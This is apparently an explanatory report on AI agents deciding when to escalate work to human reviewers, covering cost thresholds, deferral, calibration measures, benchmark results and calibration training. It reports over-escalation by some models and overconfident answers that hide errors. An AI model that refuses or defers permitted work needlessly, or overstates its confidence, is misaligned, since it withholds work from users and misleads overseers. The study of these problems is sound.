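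DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in a second theorem that a constant bias of μ moves the effective threshold from τ to τ − μ, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An operator who knew the bias could subtract it. In their experiments, however, its direction and size varied with the model and the kind of task, so a correction worked out on hotel bookings may be wrong for loan applications. Shaikh uses a bound on the excess cost to reach a related conclusion, that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for using the estimates.

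### Does a passed check justify release?

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the check passed 798, of which 720 were right, so a passed output is right 90.2% of the time. This is below the 95% threshold. Releasing a passed output costs $9.77 on average, almost twice the price of a review. A pass alone does not justify release, even at the lower threshold of 92% that applies when the reviewer errs 3% of the time.

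At these prices, ignoring the check and reviewing everything also has the lowest total cost. Releasing all 1,000 outputs would cost $20,000, since 200 are wrong. Releasing the 798 that passed and reviewing the other 202 would cost $8,810, with $7,800 from errors and $1,010 from reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost only $5,000, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. The check alone could decide which outputs to release if an error cost less than about $51, or if the agent made fewer errors. With 100 wrong outputs instead of 200, a passed output would be right 95.4% of the time, just enough for release.

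The operator can also look for a way to identify the safer outputs among the 798 that passed. The 90.2% is an average, and some outputs are probably much safer than others. Suppose the operator sorts them into three groups by the agent's confidence, and 4 of 400 are wrong in the most confident group, 8 of 200 in the next, and 66 of 198 in the last. The operator can then release only the first group, the first two, or all three.

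| Released without review | Coverage | Wrong outputs released | Error rate among released outputs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | $5,000 |
| The 400 most confident | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | $3,400 |
| The 600 most confident | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | $3,200 |
| All 798 that passed | 79.8% | 78 | 9.8% | $8,810 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20.0% | $20,000 |

The risk-coverage curve, a term used in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) and many other works, plots the error rate among released outputs against coverage. Here it rises slowly from 1% to 2%, then steeply to 9.8% and 20%. The curve would be flat at 20% if confidence were unrelated to correctness, and it would stay at zero up to 80% coverage if every correct output had higher confidence than every wrong one.

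Total cost is lowest at 60% coverage, because outputs in the second group are right 96% of the time, just above the threshold, while those in the third are right only 67%. The threshold applies to the next output to be released, not to the average of everything released. An operator who kept releasing until the average error rate reached 5% would let through another 63 outputs from the third group. About 21 of them would be wrong, at a cost of $2,100, while reviewing all 63 would have cost $315.

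The shape of the curve can matter more than the agent's raw accuracy. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking Qwen-7B's answers on the ARC-Challenge test, one by the average likelihood the model assigned to each answer and the other by the model's own verdict on it. At 80% coverage, ranking by verdict lowered the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. For an operator who could tolerate 10% errors, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. On another test, TruthfulQA, a different likelihood score did better than the model's verdict, so a curve measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

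Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems' unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### More cases than reviewers can take

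Total cost is lowest when reviewers check 400 outputs. If they have time for only 300, the operator should send the cases where review saves the most, those with the highest values of (1 − *p*)*E* − *R*. Reviewing one of the 202 flagged outputs saves about $55 on average, and reviewing one from the third group of passed outputs saves about $28. The reviewers should therefore take all the flagged outputs and 98 from the third group. The other 100 go out unreviewed, and about 33 of them will be wrong.

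Ranking actions for review by confidence gives the right order only if all errors cost the same. When costs differ, a $2,000 payment that is 98% likely to be right (an expected loss of $40) should go to the reviewer before a $100 booking that is 70% likely to be right (an expected loss of $30).

A limit on the number of reviews works like a higher price for each one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, any cap on the share of cases handed over leads to the same decisions as some cost per case. In the example, the cap of 300 reviews works like raising the price of a review from $5 to about $33, which lowers the threshold from 95% to 67%. One more review would save the difference, about $28, and the operator can use that figure to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

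Cases usually arrive over time, and escalating one now makes later ones wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the review cost in the formula with the marginal cost of deferral, which is the price of the review plus the expected increase in future costs from adding a case to the queue. If one more case causes $7 of delay, a $5 review costs $12 in total and the threshold drops from 95% to 88%. The threshold therefore changes as the queue grows or shrinks.

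Their model has only two options, release or defer, so when the queue is full the system releases every answer, however doubtful. That may be acceptable for routine customer questions, but an agent about to delete something should wait until a reviewer is free.

The operator also learns whether an answer was right only if a reviewer checks it. If the agent's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system starts releasing answers at that level without review, and it then gets no evidence that could correct an overestimate of their accuracy. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. It therefore escalates more at the start, and some of those early reviews serve mainly to gather information.

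### Sending a case to whoever is better at it

Reviewers are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" to account for this. In its example, a skin cancer detection model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

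Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best possible rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the agent to get it right. If asking does carry a penalty, the expert's advantage must outweigh it. In the notation used here, the agent should escalate when *q* − *p* > *R*/*E*, with both probabilities estimated for the case at hand.

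If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, an agent should escalate only when the reviewer is more than 5 percentage points more likely to be right. An agent that is 90% likely to be right about a fare rule should therefore escalate to a reviewer who is 98% likely to be right. If the agent is 70% likely to be right about a visa question and the reviewer only 60%, it should not escalate. For a scanned receipt that is too blurred to read, both might have a 50% chance of being right, so a review would be wasted, but neither should act on the receipt. Learning to defer assumes that either the model or the expert must give an answer, whereas an agent can also decline or ask the customer for a better scan.

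Jitkrittum and colleagues show that routing by confidence alone leads to the best decisions if the second decision-maker is equally reliable on every case. Confidence can fail if that decision-maker is a specialist, if some cases have labels so noisy that nobody can predict them, or if the cases differ from those used to fit the model. In their experiments, a separately trained routing rule did significantly better than confidence in these situations. Their method leaves both models unchanged, which suits operators who cannot retrain a commercial model. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the model and the routing rule together, so that a model of limited ability can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

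*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task with four possible labels, in which two yes-or-no facts determine the right one. The machine knows one fact and the expert knows the other. For example, the machine might have a patient's vital signs, while the expert has the patient's spoken history. If all four combinations are equally common, the machine and the expert are each right half the time alone, and so is any rule that chooses between them. A machine that asks the expert for the missing fact can always be right. An agent should therefore ask a question when the person has one missing piece of information, and hand over the whole decision only when the person can do better alone.

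*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a choice of what information to buy for the expert, since the best expert without a given document may not be the best one with it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the system must use the expert's answer unchanged. Buying that answer is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Finding out which experts are good at which cases also costs money, because they have to work through cases first. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) is an attempt to limit that expense.

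*RADE* (2026) lists several alternatives to acting besides escalating to a person, including retrieving another source, calling a stronger model and running a conventional program, and asks which one suits which kind of uncertainty. It also proposes comparing whole systems by their expected cost per request, including retries, reviews and failures. Suppose a model costs $0.10 per attempt, needs a retry on 20% of requests and a $5 review on 30%, and makes a $100 error on 4%. Its expected cost is $5.62 per request. A model that costs $0.80 per attempt, but needs retries on 5% of requests and reviews on 15% and makes errors on 2%, has an expected cost of $3.59.

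### Tasks with many steps

If a task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the result, the chance of finishing without such an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Wang and colleagues calculate that this chance is below one half by 69 steps. For a 95% chance of finishing 50 steps without an error, each step must be about 99.9% reliable.

An agent should compare the threshold with the probability that the whole task succeeds, and update that probability as the work proceeds. If it applied the threshold to each step separately, it would never escalate, because every step is 99% likely to be right, which is above 95%. Yet the task as a whole has an expected loss of $39.50. Reviewing every step would cost $250. A single $5 review just before the first irreversible action is much better value, if the reviewer can see enough to catch the earlier mistakes.

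It is tempting to calculate that chance by multiplying the agent's confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the toss of one coin. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never does. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases, although the confidence in each step was perfectly accurate. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*:

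P(success) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × …

This assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can do better. Wang and colleagues model an agent that has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, with a 5% chance at each later step that an uncorrected error becomes an irreversible failure. Over 100 steps, the agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure if it never corrects its errors, and about a 60% chance if it has a 25% chance per step of recovering. The parameters are invented, but the results suggest that catching errors early can matter as much as making fewer of them.

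Measurements have not established a single law for how real agents' failures depend on task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the simplest possibility, a constant chance of failure per unit of task length. Doubling the length then squares the probability of success, so 70% becomes 49%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds a roughly geometric decline, but with a failure rate that accelerates during the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed baseline and finds that runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong.

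*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power predicts 33.0% success on tasks about four times as long, but the model managed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist once the agent has made them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are error-free. Later steps must also be harder, or recovery rarer, than the short tasks suggested. Across all ten models, average success was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same formula gives for the short-task average. An operator should measure success on tasks as long as those the agent will face.

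Escalating also does less good once an agent has done something irreversible. An agent may be 90% sure of its plan before it cancels a flight and only 60% sure of the outcome afterwards, when a reviewer can do little to help. A threshold on risk would still favour escalating after the cancellation. Lin and colleagues instead recommend estimating the "intervention advantage", which is the expected value of the outcome if somebody steps in now minus the expected value if the agent continues. A threshold on risk is the best policy only if this advantage always rises with risk.

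Waiting can also help, since another lookup may settle the doubt with fewer resources than a review. Shaikh treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides after each step whether to continue or hand over. Under simplifying assumptions, the best policy is still a threshold, but the threshold changes as the work proceeds. Shaikh's model includes a penalty for the computation in each step but leaves out irreversible actions, which would favour handing over sooner. *ReDAct* (2026) applies learning to defer in environments with irreversible actions. A small model chooses each action but passes the decision to a larger model when it is uncertain.

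### When nobody knows what an error costs

The most serious objection is that operators rarely know *E*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that cost information is usually missing in practice and that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their costs are known and fixed, while real costs may be uncertain or depend on context.

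For ordinary errors, a rough cost estimate is often enough. If an error costs between $50 and $200 and a review costs $5, the threshold is between 90% and 97.5%. An agent that is 80% sure should escalate and one that is 99% sure should act, wherever the cost falls in that range. The operator can also calculate the error cost that a chosen threshold implies. With a $5 review, a 99% threshold implies that an error costs $500, and the operator can judge whether that is realistic.

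The operator can also set the threshold without estimating the cost of an error, by choosing a maximum error rate for released outputs and releasing as many as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses this approach for cases where the cost of rejection is hard to state. Choosing the maximum still involves a judgement about how bad errors are, but many organisations find it easier to agree on "at most 2% wrong" than on a dollar figure. Keeping the error rate within that limit on new cases is a separate statistical problem.

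The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. If an error costs the customer $100 but the operator only a $20 refund, an operator that counts only its own costs would set the threshold at 75% instead of 95%.

The formula is of little use for errors that have no sensible price. Suppose that losing a production database would cost a company $1 million and asking for confirmation costs $5. The threshold is then 99.9995%. Showing that an agent is that reliable would require observing about 600,000 database deletions without an error. No agent's estimate of its own accuracy deserves that much trust, and as the possible damage grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%.

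Fixed rules are a better way to handle such actions. Lin and colleagues describe "capability gating", which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts. This coarse restriction can limit the worst damage even when the agent's confidence is inaccurate. Governments have begun to recommend similar rules. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, announces guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The authority advises organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

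Mandatory approvals take reviewers' time from other cases, so requiring one for every sent email would soon fill the queue. A fixed rule about single actions can also miss damage that builds up. An agent could issue a thousand mistaken $40 refunds without any one of them reaching the approval limit, so the operator also needs a limit on the total.

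## Can agents tell when they are likely to be wrong?

The threshold formula depends on *p*, the agent's chance of being right on the current task. The operator can't observe *p* for a single task, so they have to estimate it beforehand from some signal that tends to go with success.

### Five sources of a confidence estimate

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prompt an agent that has just finished a task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They give the agent its full record of the task and ask it to consider any errors or unclear instructions it encountered. This takes one extra model call. On long tasks, however, the agent judges its work from the same record that may have misled it. If it misread a fare rule at step three, every later step will look consistent with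 the misreading.

A model's stated confidence may also fail to indicate whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six frontier models that misjudged the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score mostly reflected which model had produced it. This was a single, unusual task, but it shows why operators should test stated confidence before using it.

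A second source is token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, so getting these numbers takes almost no extra computation where the provider releases them. Rabanser and colleagues note that users of models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't get them. A long task also produces thousands of tokens, and many of the probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is. An agent with a bad plan can still assign high probabilities to the tokens in its next command.

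An operator can also run the same task several times and see how often the results agree, though five runs cost about five times as much as one. If the task involves irreversible actions, such as cancelling a flight, the runs need a copy of the system or must stop before the first such action. Runs can also agree on a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models' results became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because the models failed every time. The operator should compare end results rather than steps, since agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

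A probe is a small program that estimates a model's probability of success from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals and a set of training tasks with known outcomes. According to *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), probes often work best on the kind of task they were trained on and may not work well on others. A long task can easily produce situations that the training examples did not cover. Because a probe reads only the model's internal state, it may also miss changes in the outside world, such as another customer having just taken the last window seat.

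The last source is the record of the agent's actions, such as failed calls, retries, the number of steps, and whether it verified anything. A simple statistical model can use this record to estimate the probability of error without access to the agent's internals, but it needs many labelled runs and has to be refitted for each new agent. The record is somewhat informative. For example, Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on hard tasks than on easy ones. But if a wrong assumption triggers no error message, the record looks much like that of a successful run.

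Of the available methods, stated confidence costs the least to run and has the most useful measurements on agents. Rabanser and colleagues consider it the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. This is slightly overstated, because repeated runs and action records need no special access either.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Three measures are in common use, and they can disagree about which agent is best.

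**Calibration error** is the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. To measure it, an evaluator groups tasks by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every success ranks above every failure. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that at 0.5, confidence cannot distinguish right decisions from wrong ones.

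**The Brier score** is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true estimate.

Suppose three agents each do ten tasks and get eight right. A review costs $25 and an error costs $100, so each agent escalates any task where its confidence is below 75%.

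| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten tasks (8 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | $200 |
| B | 100% on five tasks (5 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | $125 |
| C | 90% on eight tasks (8 right), 40% on two (0 right) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.04 | $50 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation. It states 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time, so its confidence doesn't show which two tasks it got wrong. At this threshold it escalates nothing and delivers both errors. Agent C has the worst calibration of the three, yet it escalates exactly the two tasks it got wrong.

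B's eight successes and two failures form 16 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 10 pairs, and the two are tied in the other 6. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Agent C's fault is also much easier to fix. An operator with enough past results can work out that "90%" from this agent means nearly 100% and "40%" means nearly zero, then relabel the numbers. Relabelling doesn't help with agent A, because it gives every task the same number. Fixing poor discrimination requires a different signal or a better agent.

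AUROC averages over all levels of confidence, but an operator with a 95% threshold cares mainly about the highest levels. Errors made with high confidence are the most likely to pass a high threshold, so *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* also reports the share of errors made with at least 90% confidence.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured all this for 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that call for web browsing, files and code. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and an agent succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state. Each agent did the tasks several times and rated its confidence after finishing.

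On GAIA, calibration errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.62 and AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.80, according to Princeton's dashboard page *Benchmark: GAIA*. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from GAIA and τ-bench, reports errors from 0.07 to 0.64 and AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, had the worst calibration. Its error was 0.67 and its AUROC 0.41 in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, so it tended to state higher confidence when it failed than when it succeeded.

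The next table compares an older and a newer model from each of two companies. The figures come from the dashboard's pages *Provider: Google*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from its GAIA results. The dashboard subtracts calibration error and Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, but the table shows the original measures, for which lower is better. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated Brier score of an agent that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence and so has no discrimination.

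| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
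| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The newer model is better calibrated in every pair. On GAIA, however, both newer models are worse than their predecessors at discrimination, meaning telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is close to chance. Only GPT-5.5 on GAIA gets a clearly better Brier score than a baseline that always predicts the model's average accuracy. For both Gemini models, an operator would get a better score by using that baseline instead of the stated confidence.

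Rabanser and colleagues attribute the better calibration to training that tempers overconfidence. For Gemini, a simpler explanation is that the newer model is right more often. An agent that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its failure rate, which on τ-bench would be 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The measured errors are 0.40 and 0.19, so the newer model apparently still states close to 100% on nearly every task. GPT-5.5 did change, since its error of 0.11 is about half what constant certainty would produce. Claude models generally had the strongest calibration, although Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

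The researchers also plotted accuracy against coverage. On GAIA, accuracy rose modestly for most models as coverage fell, and more strongly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, most curves looked no better than random, and the researchers credit only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 with a modest ability to pick out their failures. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 seems inconsistent with that, but the τ-bench estimates are imprecise. They come from only 26 tasks, so a model that is right 80% of the time fails on about five, and repeated runs of the same task add little independent evidence.

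Only 26 tasks remain because 24 of the original 50 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. An agent looks overconfident when it does a task correctly but is marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 0.44 to 0.23. Anyone who measures an agent's confidence should therefore check the answer key first.

The three invented confidence groups in the earlier cost example have an AUROC of 0.85, higher than any of the 15 models reached on GAIA. Calibration and discrimination were slightly worse, on average, on GAIA's harder tasks.

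### Using a known chance of error

An agent can escalate badly because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges that chance correctly and then applies a poor threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to separate the two. They tested eight models on records of real human decisions:

- whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
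- whether crowdworkers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher

The model first predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. In the main condition, it also received the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that kind, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. Models given this information have little need to estimate their own accuracy, so differences in escalation mostly reflect differences in their thresholds for escalating.

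All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but they started from very different rates. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to its escalation rates and took the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below shows, based on the threshold formula, how many times worse than a review an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

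| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. No threshold in the table is wrong in itself, because the prompt did not mention costs. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money and kept the same instructions would get an agent that behaves as if errors were five times as expensive. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious than the smaller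 one.

The researchers then removed the signal, so a model's escalation rate depended on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by finding the signal level that had produced the same escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Individual estimates are rough because the inference is indirect and some escalation curves rose and fell irregularly.

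GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But the average hides large errors in both directions. The model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments.

The models' confidence in their accuracy was also largely unrelated to how readily they escalated cases. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy highest but still escalated most cases. An operator therefore has to measure both confidence and willingness to escalate.

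To test whether models could follow a given threshold, the researchers told two of them that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss, given the accuracy in the signal.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
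|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither giving Qwen the costs nor letting it reason did much alone. With reasoning, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. With both changes, it had the costs and could reason about them. Each reasoning condition used only 50 scenarios, so the percentages are approximate.

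Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on example answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above one. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, even on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

Without the signal, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because at most of the cost ratios in the test a poor guess could still lead to the right decision. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, for example, the threshold is 98%, and any guess in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught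 it to apply a threshold but did not improve its estimates of its own chance of being right. In ordinary work nobody supplies that number, so an operator using this method needs to get it from one of the five sources.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models produce confident falsehoods because most tests reward guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

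The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases.

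The second half explains why this mostly doesn't happen. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

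Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, so a coding agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken repair.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

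*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. With a target of 75%, the guessing model in the example scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the abstaining model still scores 60. This is the escalation threshold in another form. The $5 review and $100 error of the earlier example correspond to a target of 95% and a penalty of 19 points.

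Unless the examiner states the target, a model has to guess how cautious to be. Stating it also allows a test that doesn't require the model to give probabilities. An evaluator can ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration.

Most replies accept the argument but add other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers and pass that preference on to models trained on their ratings. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar diagnosis by DeVilling. If raters are also a cause, changing the benchmarks would fix only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and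 has only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". An agent can also ask a question, run another check or do the safe part of a job.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but abstaining helps only to the extent that the model is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong. A penalty for errors may just make a model more hesitant, as the strong instruction in AGENTABSTAIN did to Claude Opus 4.7.

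### Training for calibrated confidence

Training experiments give some support to the argument about scoring. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones regardless of confidence. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 54.3% to 62.1%, but the calibration error of a probe attached to the model also rose, from 0.101 to 0.130.

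The most direct alternative is to reward "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of one for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and zero for a wrong answer. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in a test of obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it was mostly dropping questions it would have got wrong, though it gave somewhat fewer right answers overall. A model trained on such a reward alone would do best by abstaining on every question, so the size of the reward has to be chosen carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models.

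A fixed reward sets a single level of caution, though, while an operator may want a confidence target of 75% for booking meeting rooms and 99% for payments. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on targets stated in the prompt produced much the same behaviour at every target. It presents RLEC, a method that trains a model to decide whether to answer or abstain based on the target it is given.

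Other methods train the confidence number itself. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by Damani and colleagues, the model gives an answer and a confidence *c*. Its reward is

*y* − λ(*y* − *c*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets the weight of the Brier penalty. With λ = 1, a model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64 on average if it states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. The reward therefore favours both right answers and honest confidence.

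Wang, Zuo and colleagues found this hard to balance in practice, because a heavier penalty improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Their method, RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), uses a probe and focuses on ranking. During training, they cut off the model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately and recorded how often it was right. The model earned extra reward if the probe gave higher confidence at points that usually led to a right answer than at points that usually led to a wrong one.

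| Training method | Source of confidence | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.177 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.110 |
| RLCR | Stated | 61.0% | 0.189 | 0.562 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.102 |

RLCM kept almost all the gain in accuracy and had the lowest calibration error in both fields. Much of its lead over RLCR may come from the probe, because ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not train for calibration, also beat RLCR when the researchers read its confidence with a probe. The fair comparison is between RLCM and ordinary reinforcement learning with a probe on both, where RLCM's calibration error was lower by 0.039 on mathematics and 0.008 on science. RLCR had a lower calibration error than RLCM on the easiest mathematics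 test (0.065 against 0.133), but its stated confidence was badly calibrated on science questions, a field outside its training.

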